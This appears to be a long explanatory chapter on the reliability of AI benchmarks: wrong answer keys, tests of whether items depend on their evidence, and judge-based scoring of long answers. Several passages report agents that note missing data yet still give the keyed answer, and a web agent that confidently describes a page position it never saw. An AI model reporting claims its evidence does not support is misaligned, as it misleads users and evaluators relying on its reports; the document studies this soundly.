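*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For all but the smallest samples, this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Items checked, with no wrong keys | Upper 95% limit on the key error rate |
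|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

Two random samples of FLAME's finance items, one of 80 and one of 22 personal finance items, contained no wrong keys. If 6.5% of keys were wrong, the published rate for MMLU, a sample of 80 would contain no wrong keys less than 1% of the time, so the larger sample is evidence that the error rate there is lower than MMLU's. A sample of 22 would contain none about 23% of the time, so the smaller sample doesn't show that FLAME's personal finance items are any better than MMLU's.

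When a sample contains errors, auditors can calculate a confidence interval for the error rate with the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For FLAME, which had three wrong keys in 100 machine-learning items, the 95% interval is 0.6% to 8.5%. That range includes the published error rates for MMLU and GSM8K, so FLAME's apparent advantage over them could be due to chance.

These limits assume that the sample is random and that reviewers notice every wrong key. If they notice only 80% of wrong keys, finding none in a sample of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.6%, instead of 3.7%. A limit also applies only to the fault that the reviewers counted. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), which maps what language models know, reports a check in which the evidence contradicted none of the keys, and puts the upper limit for such contradictions at 0.2%.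 In the same check, the recorded sentence was not enough to settle the answer in 12.1% of cases.

Showing that an answer key's error rate is below 1% requires checking about 300 items and finding no errors in the key. FLAME's experts needed 24 minutes per problem, and at that rate the check would take about 120 hours.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page on the benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

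| | Before the update | Corrected | Removed | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 42% covers all the errors that the update addressed, so the share of wrong keys may be lower. Most of the faulty problems could be repaired, but Epoch AI removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and 5 of the 300 in the others. Vetting had missed all of these errors, probably because solving such a problem independently takes so long that reviewers are tempted to read the author's solution instead, which makes subtle mistakes easier to overlook.

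Outsiders can't do much to check the corrected version, because benchmark builders often hide the problems to keep them out of training data. Only 12 of FrontierMath's problems are public.

### Humanity's Last Exam and what counts as an error

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). To select for difficulty, the exam included only questions that leading models had failed. Reviewers then assessed the questions, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

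Like AutoBencher's search for low scores, this filter can favour items with wrong keys. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The filter keeps 19 of the 95 sound questions and probably all 5 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Careful review after the filter could lower that share, but five minutes is little time to check a question meant to be too hard for every model.

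FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for research, used a literature-search agent and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers then reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves, and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the figure rose to 25%. Part of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how much disagreement each team required before counting a question as faulty.

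Some disputed keys are easy to check against a document. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the key is one hour. FutureHouse's reviewers found that the pharmacy standard sets this limit for vials, and concluded that the contents of an ampule must be used at once. Other disputes are about what the question means. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key is oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of this element. It is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, but chemists predict that it is a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas.

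In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and rationale separately, several models attempted each item eight times, and another group of experts made the final decision. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Two teams then independently proposed repairs for the faulty items, and experts chose or combined their versions. This produced 1,143 revised items and left 689 whose validity the reviewers could not establish.

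Not all of the 73% of exam items that failed to pass unchanged had wrong keys. Some revisions changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores, and some items remained uncertain partly because of the limits of the reviewers' expertise. Among the 73%, reviewers could approve more than 92% of the questions in mathematics and in biology and medicine, but they left roughly two-thirds or more undecided in physics, engineering and the humanities.

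Even a confident correction can be disputed. One item concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. The item asks what acceptance rate to expect in a test where the same model serves as both the draft and main model. The original key was slightly below 1, because graphics chips carry out the draft and main calculations differently, which creates tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1, the value the formula gives. An engineer running the test could still observe a rate slightly below 1, so the better key depends on whether the question is about the algorithm itself or how it runs on hardware.

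Revising the question or answer of text-only items raised the tested models' scores on those items by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. This is some evidence that many of the original items were faulty, since a random change to a key would rarely make it match a model's answer. But models had helped flag the items and suggest repairs, so their agreement with the new keys is not fully independent confirmation.

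### Comparing error rates

People wrote the questions in MMLU, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and the tests in SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found about 30% of tasks broken. Less ambitious tests have errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed statistics exam questions that at most one of the tested models had answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, experts found that about 3% of sampled frontier-science items had wrong reference answers or impossible conditions.

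A 7.5% error rate in model-written textbook items is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer questions written by people. Choosing between the two kinds of benchmark requires comparing their error rates, but the published rates rarely measure the same thing. MMLU's 6.5% includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys, which may be why it is more than twice the 2.9% implied by Yue and Vance's figures. The Humanity's Last Exam figures come from questions that several models had already answered incorrectly, and XL-DocBench's 41% applies to candidates that never entered the benchmark.

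A fair test would mix random samples of human-written and model-written items on the same subject and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 6.5%, reviewers would need to check about 580 items of each kind. At 24 minutes per item, that would take more than 460 hours.

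## Testing whether an item needs its evidence

A model may be able to answer an item without its evidence, either from memory or by ruling out the other options, even when the item's key is correct and well supported. To test for this, benchmark builders change the model's input and check whether its answers change too.

### Taking the evidence away

The simplest test is to ask the same question without the evidence. On questions about Mexican regulations in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), models got 16% to 36% right without the official text and 97% to 100% with it, and no model got an item right without the text and wrong with it. Most of these items therefore need their evidence.

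Tests of image understanding do much worse. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) removed the images and videos from six widely used benchmarks, and four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing explains some of this, since a model that normally gets 60% of five-option questions right would keep a third of its score by choosing at random. But the researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used general knowledge and patterns in the questions and answers.

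The wording of the prompt affects how models score without the evidence. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Builders often use the prompt that mentions the missing image to find items that don't need their images, so they probably miss some. The Mexican test let models decline to answer, which can also lower the scores they get without evidence. On a separate set of questions, two of ten models scored 11 to 13 points higher when they had to answer, which is far too small a difference to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

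It is hard to delete the items that fail the test without also deleting sound ones. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two. But if three models guess independently on five-option questions, at least one will be right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, so the procedure would delete about half of a benchmark that truly required its images. GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of the remaining microscopy questions right with the images, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. All three models had answered these questions incorrectly without the image, so the wording may point towards a wrong option. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order, would distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge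 while deleting fewer questions.

A builder can also remove the question and show a model only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an item whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that the second strategy is common. On two benchmarks, when models tried to infer the missing question, their guess matched the real one about 80% of the time if they picked the right option, and 9–13% of the time if they picked a wrong one. Inferring the question takes knowledge, so it may be acceptable in a general exam, but in a reading test both strategies let a model answer without using the document.

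### Removing only the critical part

Removing one part of the evidence at a time, instead of all of it, shows which parts a question needs. XL-DocBench's builders did this with sections, and *WildTrace* (2026), a test of reasoning over long texts, does it with clues. *WildTrace* also rejects any item that can be fully answered from a single clue. Some builders add distracting text instead, but *REALHOP* (2026) points out that this can make a benchmark harder without making the questions depend on their evidence.

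In *Recall or Recheck?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used targeted removal in a test of agents with long-term memory. They simulated ten phones, each with more than a year of messages, notes, orders and other records, and created 513 tasks. Some tasks need records that are no longer on the phone and remain only in the agent's memory. To validate the tasks, they checked whether a task could be solved with all of its designated records, with none of them, and with only the critical ones removed. Reviewers also looked for the same information elsewhere on the phone, because an agent that found it there could pass without using its memory.

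The agent Qwen3.8-Max completed none of the tasks that relied entirely on records that had disappeared when it had no memory, and 48% of them when it had a simple searchable memory. The second result is needed because a score of zero alone could also mean that the tasks were impossible.

The documents left after the evidence is removed can distort the test. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that six models, given four attempts at each BrowseComp question and no search tools, answered 26.1% correctly on average. When the models searched a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the answers, the average fell to 6.2%. The remaining irrelevant and misleading documents apparently led the models away from correct answers. A builder who ran only the second test would conclude that nearly all the questions needed their evidence, even though the models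 could answer about a quarter of them from memory.

### Documents newer than the model

*YourBench* uses documents published after 1 March 2025 because the models of the time couldn't have memorised them. The collection, Tempora-0325, covers eight kinds of source, including government, legal, medical and sports pages, and a smaller version gives each kind equal weight. If a model's answer conflicts with one of these documents, outdated knowledge from training is a likely cause. But the documents were released along with more than 150,000 questions based on them, so newer models may have been trained on both.

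A new document can also repeat an old fact. The reviewers for *LiveBrowseComp* identified the pages from the previous 90 days that each question relied on, and discarded the question if they could replace all of those pages with older ones. The builders also excluded major news, which can reach a model within days through later rounds of training. Without search, all the tested agents scored below 2%. With search, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed a similar amount of effort for both.

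### Questions the source cannot answer

Another approach is to add questions whose answers are missing from the source and check whether the model reports that they are missing. *DeclineCraft* (October 2026) does this with the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*, which often gains new items. The tested models can search only the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The benchmark has 700 questions answerable from this version and 300 about facts from pages created later.

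To write an unanswerable question, a generator first describes a player's situation using the old pages. A program finds a related passage in the new pages, and the generator lists facts from it that similar old passages don't contain. The program picks one of these facts, and the generator writes a question about it. A different model then checks that the relevant old passages neither state nor imply the fact. The builders dropped questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have revealed the subject, and reviewed all the unanswerable questions themselves.

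One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. The models responded in three ways:

- Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer.
- Qwen3 32B denied that the item existed and gave its value as 0.
- Llama 3.3 70B, which had no passages in this test, made up a value of 8.

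Only the first counts as a correct abstention. Denying the premise would be right for the false-premise questions in IRB, but here the model had no evidence that the item didn't exist.

Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without the wiki and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. When models could request more passages, the abstention rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Larger models answered more accurately but weren't significantly better at abstaining. The test needs answerable questions because a model could score 100% on abstention by declining every question. Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had trained to abstain, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

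"Unanswerable" here means that the available sources don't establish the answer, but a model may still guess it. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on these questions without any passages, although its training data ended before the new pages existed. It probably extended older rules to new items. The benchmark deliberately includes some questions that can be answered this way, such as whether copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. The prompt didn't warn models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge, and such a warning might have prevented some of the denials.

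Sources can also fail to answer a question because they contradict each other. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) kept 40 questions fixed while adding, removing, contradicting or distracting from their evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash handled most of these changes well but still answered in 5% of cases with contradictory evidence.

### Changing the evidence

A model that recognises when evidence is missing may still ignore evidence it is given. A builder can test for this by editing the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a method for text in which a model proposes a false answer of the same type as the true one, and the false answer replaces the true one throughout the passages. A verifier must then give the true answer from the original passages and the false answer from the edited ones. This method produced 1,100 verified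 pairs from two question sets, but the reliability of each pair depends on how accurately the verifier reads the passages.

For numerical data, a calculation can replace the verifier. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested agents that write and run code to analyse biological data. Their main source was BAISBench, which pairs multiple-choice questions with files from published single-cell studies. The files record how active each gene is in individual cells. One question asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the key is PECAM1.

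For each item, Zhang and Li fixed a reference statistic in advance, a calculation that determines which option the data support. In this case they took each gene's average activity in endothelial cells and subtracted its average in all other cells. The option with the largest difference is the supported answer, and in the original file that is PECAM1. They then made three kinds of edit:

- A null edit keeps the supported answer the same. For every item, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the samples.
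- A withdrawal removes the support for any answer. For the tendon item, they deleted PECAM1 from the data.
- A flip makes another option the supported answer. They swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data now supported PAX7.

They recomputed the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header. To prevent such clues, a program now rewrites every version, including the original, in the same format.

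### The deleted gene

Claude Opus 5.5 analysed the tendon file without PECAM1 and reported that the gene was missing. It still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks. The table shows all 16 runs on this item.

| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (all Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but reports that the data don't support an answer | PAX7 |
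| 2 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| 11 (five different agents) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

The benchmark's score is 16 out of 16 both on the original data and after the deletion. After the swap, the benchmark still uses the original answer key, so the 11 runs whose answers didn't reflect the change get full marks, and the five whose answers reflected it get none.

Zhang and Li propose evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) as a stricter measure. Let *E* be the original data, *W* the version with the evidence withdrawn and *F* the flipped version. Write *a*(*E*) for the agent's answer on *E*, *k* for the key and *k*′ for the answer that the flipped data support. Then

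EGA = Pr[ *a*(*E*) = *k*, and (*a*(*W*) ≠ *a*(*E*) or the agent flags *W*), and *a*(*F*) = *k*′ ]

An agent flags *W* when it reports that the data don't support an answer. A correct answer earns credit only if the agent also reacts to the withdrawal and follows the flip. On the tendon item, only the three Haiku runs do both, so EGA is 3/16, or 19%.

### Why a single run cannot settle it

Zhang and Li also argue that no score computed from a run on the original data can establish that an answer is grounded. Any such run, including its code, output and explanations, could come from either of two agents: one that would change its answer if given the flipped data, and one that would keep it. Only the first agent's answer depends on the evidence in the required way, but a scorer that sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score, however closely it reads the explanations.

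This rules out certainty, but a single run can still be strong evidence. If a question asks for a number that nobody could know or guess, an agent that gets it right has almost certainly used the data. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question about a well-known gene is much weaker evidence, because the agent could have remembered the answer or guessed it.

### What the agents did

Zhang and Li identified 22 of BAISBench's 193 discovery questions that a single reference statistic could decide. They dropped four of these because the original data didn't support the key. In one, two cell types tied; in another, a gene was missing from the files; and in the other two, a different gene fitted better than the keyed one. These keys may match what the original studies reported, but an agent couldn't derive them from the supplied files. Checking the statistic before editing anything therefore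 also audits the keys.

The table gives results for the remaining 18 questions, with three runs per agent on each version.

| Agent's model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| Claude average | 95% | 83% | 61% | 41% |
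| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Null edits changed the Claude agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did, so the changes after other edits aren't just noise. With the evidence withdrawn, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In 35% of these runs, they reported that the data couldn't support an answer, but in 84% of those cases they chose the answer marked correct anyway.

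The answer format was partly responsible, because the questions had no option for missing evidence. When the researchers added one, the Claude agents never chose it on intact data but chose it in 57% of runs after evidence was withdrawn. Credit for matching the original answer key fell from 77% to 31%.

Some of the gap between 95% and 41% may reflect elimination based on the data. An agent that measures three genes, finds that none fits and picks the missing fourth has used the evidence, but this measure gives it no credit unless it also reports the missing data. Following the flip is a more direct sign of using the data, and the Claude agents did that in 61% of runs. Haiku's lead is also uncertain, because it sometimes changed its answer after a withdrawal without reporting missing data. In a stricter version that requires such a report, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

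Having a model judge read the analysis didn't solve the problem. With the original key in its prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 preferred a run that followed the flip over one that didn't in only about 12% of cases. This rose to 83% when it was told that matching the key wasn't enough.

### Hiding the gene names

Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes to test whether prior knowledge was interfering. They used the same codes in the questions, options and data, so the tasks could still be solved by analysis.

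| Claude agents, ten tasks | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Follows the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could evidently analyse the flipped data, but often didn't act on it when they recognised the genes. Zhang and Li call competition from prior knowledge an important explanation but not necessarily the only one, because familiar names can influence an analysis in other ways. In the main experiment, agents followed the flip in 62% of runs where they had known the answer without data and in 57% of the others, which doesn't fit the prior-knowledge explanation neatly.

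The results come from a small set of questions, so the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 follows a flip is wide, from 39% to 80%. Zhang and Li built and checked every edit by hand, and each version needs its own full run. The method also requires a statistic that can decide the answer. This rules out questions such as an essay on the causes of a war, and it excluded most of BAISBench. Zhang and Li added four synthetic problems from GeneBench-Pro, a genetics benchmark, but found no suitable edit for its other six public problems.

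### When ignoring the evidence is reasonable

In one flipped item, the file showed the gene for rhodopsin, a pigment of the eye's rod cells, as most active in cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the column was probably mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. A scientist who knew where the gene is active would also have good reason to doubt the file, and the agent was right to be suspicious, since the researchers had moved the values. Its answer still counts against evidence-grounded accuracy.

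Zhang and Li reply that their measure doesn't penalise prior knowledge and tests only whether the answer stays responsive to the data supplied in that run. They add that in most of the runs where the agent kept the key, it never mentioned a conflict, and that agents followed only 67% of the flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents were weighing the evidence sensibly, but it doesn't cover the rhodopsin case, where the agent reported the conflict and still got no credit.

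Following the evidence can also make a model wrong. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one statement in a passage to support a specific wrong answer, then tested models on questions they had answered correctly without any passage. On one set of trivia questions, seven models run through online services gave the planted answer in 20–25% of cases on average when told to trust the documents above all, and in 8–13% when they could rely on what they had learned in training. In a separate check on two small models, stricter instructions to trust the documents produced more of these errors, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't establish that those instructions helped the models correct earlier wrong answers.

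Zhou and colleagues count a switch to the planted answer as a failure, while Zhang and Li count a similar switch as a success. The right scoring depends on whether the item is about what is true or what the supplied material shows, and the wording doesn't always make this clear. The tendon question is about which gene "was used" to identify the cells, and editing the file can't change that fact about a past study. If the question were which of the four genes best marks endothelial cells in the supplied file, PAX7 would be the only right answer after the swap.

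## Scoring long answers against sources

There is no single correct way to summarize a drug's risks, and a judge that grades a summary as a whole will mostly go by how it reads. But the drug's label can show whether each claim is correct, so a scorer can split the summary into claims, look for evidence for each one, decide whether the evidence supports it, and combine the verdicts.

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, measured the share of claims in model-written biographies that Wikipedia supported. A year later, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which replaced Wikipedia with web searches that a language model runs for each claim and uses to judge it. They also gave credit for the number of supported claims, up to a target, so that a model couldn't get full marks for writing one supported sentence.

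### Four claims about Divigel

Suppose a model summarises Divigel's risks like this: "Divigel's boxed warning names endometrial cancer. It also names dementia. The gel raises the risk of gallbladder disease requiring surgery two- to fourfold, and causes 11 extra strokes a year per 10,000 women."

The scorer first rewrites these sentences as four claims that each make sense alone. For example, "It also names dementia" becomes "Divigel's boxed warning names dementia". The scorer then checks each claim against the 2026 label.

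| Claim | Evidence in the label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The boxed warning names endometrial cancer | The boxed warning is about endometrial cancer | Supported |
| The boxed warning names dementia | The boxed warning no longer mentions dementia | Contradicted |
| The gel raises the risk of gallbladder disease requiring surgery two- to fourfold | The warnings report this increase for estrogen | Supported |
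| The gel causes 11 extra strokes a year per 10,000 women | 45 strokes per 10,000 women-years on an estrogen tablet, 34 on placebo, and a caution about applying this to other products | Unsupported |

The last claim is the easiest to misjudge because it takes a real figure (45 minus 34) out of context. A scorer that retrieved the figures without the accompanying caution would probably accept the claim, so the result depends on how much of the surrounding text the scorer retrieves.

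The same four verdicts can produce very different scores. If the score is the share of supported claims, the answer gets 50%. If a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it, the answer fails. If each supported claim earns a point and each other claim loses one, the answer gets zero.

The all-or-nothing rule suits uses where one invented fact does real harm, but it penalizes long answers. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a 10-claim answer passes 82% of the time and a 30-claim answer only 55%.

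### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) uses the all-or-nothing rule. Each of its 1,719 examples contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. People wrote the requests, which cover fields such as medicine, law and finance. Google DeepMind published 860 examples and kept 859 private.

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first check whether an answer meets the request. Without this step, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. The paper gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that answer, but the answer is useless to the user. The benchmark disqualifies an answer only if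 all three judges reject it. Disqualifying these answers lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved the top model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to second place.

Each judge then decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and the final score averages the judges' results. Jacovi and colleagues found that the models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, and using several judges reduces the effect of this bias.

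They also tested seven prompts for the support check on 402 answers that people had labelled. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on a whole answer, it passed 94% of the unsupported answers. Another prompt had it label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of evidence, and quote the relevant text. It then passed only 32% of the unsupported answers, but wrongly failed 17% of the supported ones, up from 1%. Splitting the answer into sentences doesn't explain all of the change, because this prompt also included an instruction to be very strict. With a similar prompt that lacked the instruction, GPT-4o passed 53% of the unsupported answers.

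The first leader, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with the same requests but new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

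The new judges are stricter, so the drop from 83.6% doesn't mean that models got worse. The top four models in December 2025 came from the same two companies as the judges, and two of the four were the judges themselves. Favouritism could explain some of their lead, although the 3.23% favouritism that Jacovi and colleagues measured is much smaller than most of the gaps in the table.

### How often the judges are wrong

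Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published rates imply the following counts.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers caught, out of 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Supported answers wrongly failed, out of 252 | 42 | 69 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the unsupported answers, and GPT-5 missed a third. Because 79% of the answers were supported, a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with people more often than either model did. That judge would catch no unsupported answers, so Cheng and colleagues chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers.

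These errors make it hard to read a score as the percentage of answers that are supported. If the judges made them at the same rate for every model, a model whose answers were all supported would score only about 78%, so GPT-5.2's 76% would be close to the maximum. A model with no supported answers would still score about 42%. The error rates evidently vary, because OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%, and disqualified answers probably explain only part of that shortfall. Still, a model could probably score 76% even if far fewer than 24% of its answers contained an unsupported claim.

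### Meeting the request without support

A model can easily meet every stated requirement of a shopping request by making things up. *The AI Consumer Index*, a benchmark from Mercor, tests for this with 400 hidden tasks in shopping, gaming, food and home repair. In one public example, a user wants two laptops that cost no more than 800 Canadian dollars and can run a particular game.

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) describes a scoring process with three stages:

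- The answer must pass a "hurdle", the core of the request. For the laptops, this is the price limit. An answer that fails the hurdle scores zero.
- For each further criterion, such as enough storage, the judge checks whether the answer states that the product meets it. If not, the criterion scores zero.
- If the criterion depends on facts from the web, the judge checks the claim against the pages the model retrieved. A supported claim earns a point, and an unsupported one loses a point.

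Only gaming and shopping tasks use the third stage. In tests of ten models with web search at the end of November 2025, pass rates on these checks ranged from 38.0% for Gemini 3 Pro to 70.8% for GPT-5.1. At 38.0%, a model loses an average of 0.24 points per check, so it would often score higher by leaving the fact out. The checks differed between models because a claim reaches the third stage only if the answer appears to meet the criterion.

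A model's pass rate on criteria that needed a source could differ widely from its pass rate on all criteria. Gemini 3 Pro's was 27.6 percentage points lower, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 12.0 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro had outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on FACTS Grounding, which includes the document in the prompt. A model that follows a supplied document closely may not follow pages it finds itself as closely.

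### What a web agent has seen

Nam, Cho and colleagues studied agents that operate a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. In one example, an agent had to report what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It reached a search page with loosely related results, such as one on "diabetes burnout", and then confidently described a WebMD position that appeared nowhere on the screen.

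For *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. Each task has a list of facts an agent must see before it can justify an answer. For example, if a user wants compact furniture for occasional guests, the agent has to see that the item works as a bed and suits a small room. The agent can choose any item that meets these conditions and reach it by any route.

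A judge extracts the visible text and other details from the screenshots, then matches them with the list and the claims in the final answer. This gives three success rates, each stricter than the last.

| Agent's model and tasks | Task completed | Required evidence also seen | Final claims also supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, English | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, English | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
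| GPT-5.4, English | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Korean | 81.3% | 70.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Korean | 74.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Korean | 56.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |

In English, Claude completed more tasks than GPT-5.4 but fewer with full support. Nam and colleagues also tried 45 tasks from Online Mind2Web, an existing benchmark. On these, 43.1% of attempts succeeded, 41.3% succeeded with the required evidence on screen, and 34.8% also had supported claims. The drop from 41.3% to 34.8% is only about three tasks, so the larger gaps in the main experiment are better evidence of the problem.

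Telling the Gemini agent not to rely on its internal knowledge raised the share of completed tasks with full support from 64% to 68% on the English tasks and from 56% to 70% on the Korean tasks. But the agent completed far fewer tasks, so the overall rate of supported success fell in both languages.

The judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time on 126 attempts. Agreement was 89% to 97% with extracted text, depending on the length of the attempt, and 58% to 72% when the judge worked directly from screenshots, which suggests that extracting the evidence first helped. Three people also reviewed the 27 Gemini attempts that the judge had marked as completing the task but missing evidence, and all three confirmed that evidence was missing in 25 of them.

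EVIDENT deliberately gives no credit to an agent that correctly remembers a fact but doesn't check it. This is reasonable for prices and opening hours, but less so for facts that rarely change. An agent can also pass without using the evidence on the screen. A scorer could detect this only by changing the page, as Zhang and Li changed their gene data.

### Links and traceable claims

Citations make an answer easier to check, but a reader who sees a link may assume that someone has already checked it. A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. When *ACE* scores the links that models provide, it mostly tests whether the page exists, subtracting a point for a broken or invented link. On shopping tasks in November 2025, average link scores ranged from −54% for Gemini 3 Pro, which means at least 54% of its link criteria lost a point, to 15% for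 GPT-5.1. Link scores were much higher on gaming tasks, where GPT-5 reached 70%.

More recently, *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents that analyse data, where the evidence is a table or a calculation instead of a web page. It split the agents' answers into single claims and measured the share that could be traced to the evidence the agent had made available. For agents built on general-purpose models, this share ranged from 59.5% for Qwen3 8B to 78.5% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy was a poor guide to the share of traceable claims. The agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall task score in this group, 73.2, but 73.6% of its claims were traceable, compared with 74.2% for the agent using GPT-5.2, which scored 65.0.

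Their own system, VeriGraph, reached 87.6%. It records a chain from the raw data through each calculation to each claim, and an agent can attach a claim only to a value that exists in the program. This prevents an invented number from passing as a result, but it doesn't ensure that the agent describes the number correctly. If a program computes a 12.3% rise in units sold and the agent reports it as a rise in revenue, the claim is wrong even though the chain is complete. A person or a judge still has to compare the description with the calculation.

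The comparison also favours VeriGraph somewhat, because its developers trained it to show its evidence. Some untraceable claims from the other agents may have been correct.

### What a claim count leaves out

If a scorer counted only supported claims, the sentence "Divigel's boxed warning names endometrial cancer" would get 100% as a complete summary of the drug's risks, because it is fully supported, even though it omits stroke, blood clots and gallbladder disease. The eligibility check in FACTS Grounding would probably reject an answer this short, but it might accept a fluent, page-long answer that left out one contraindication.

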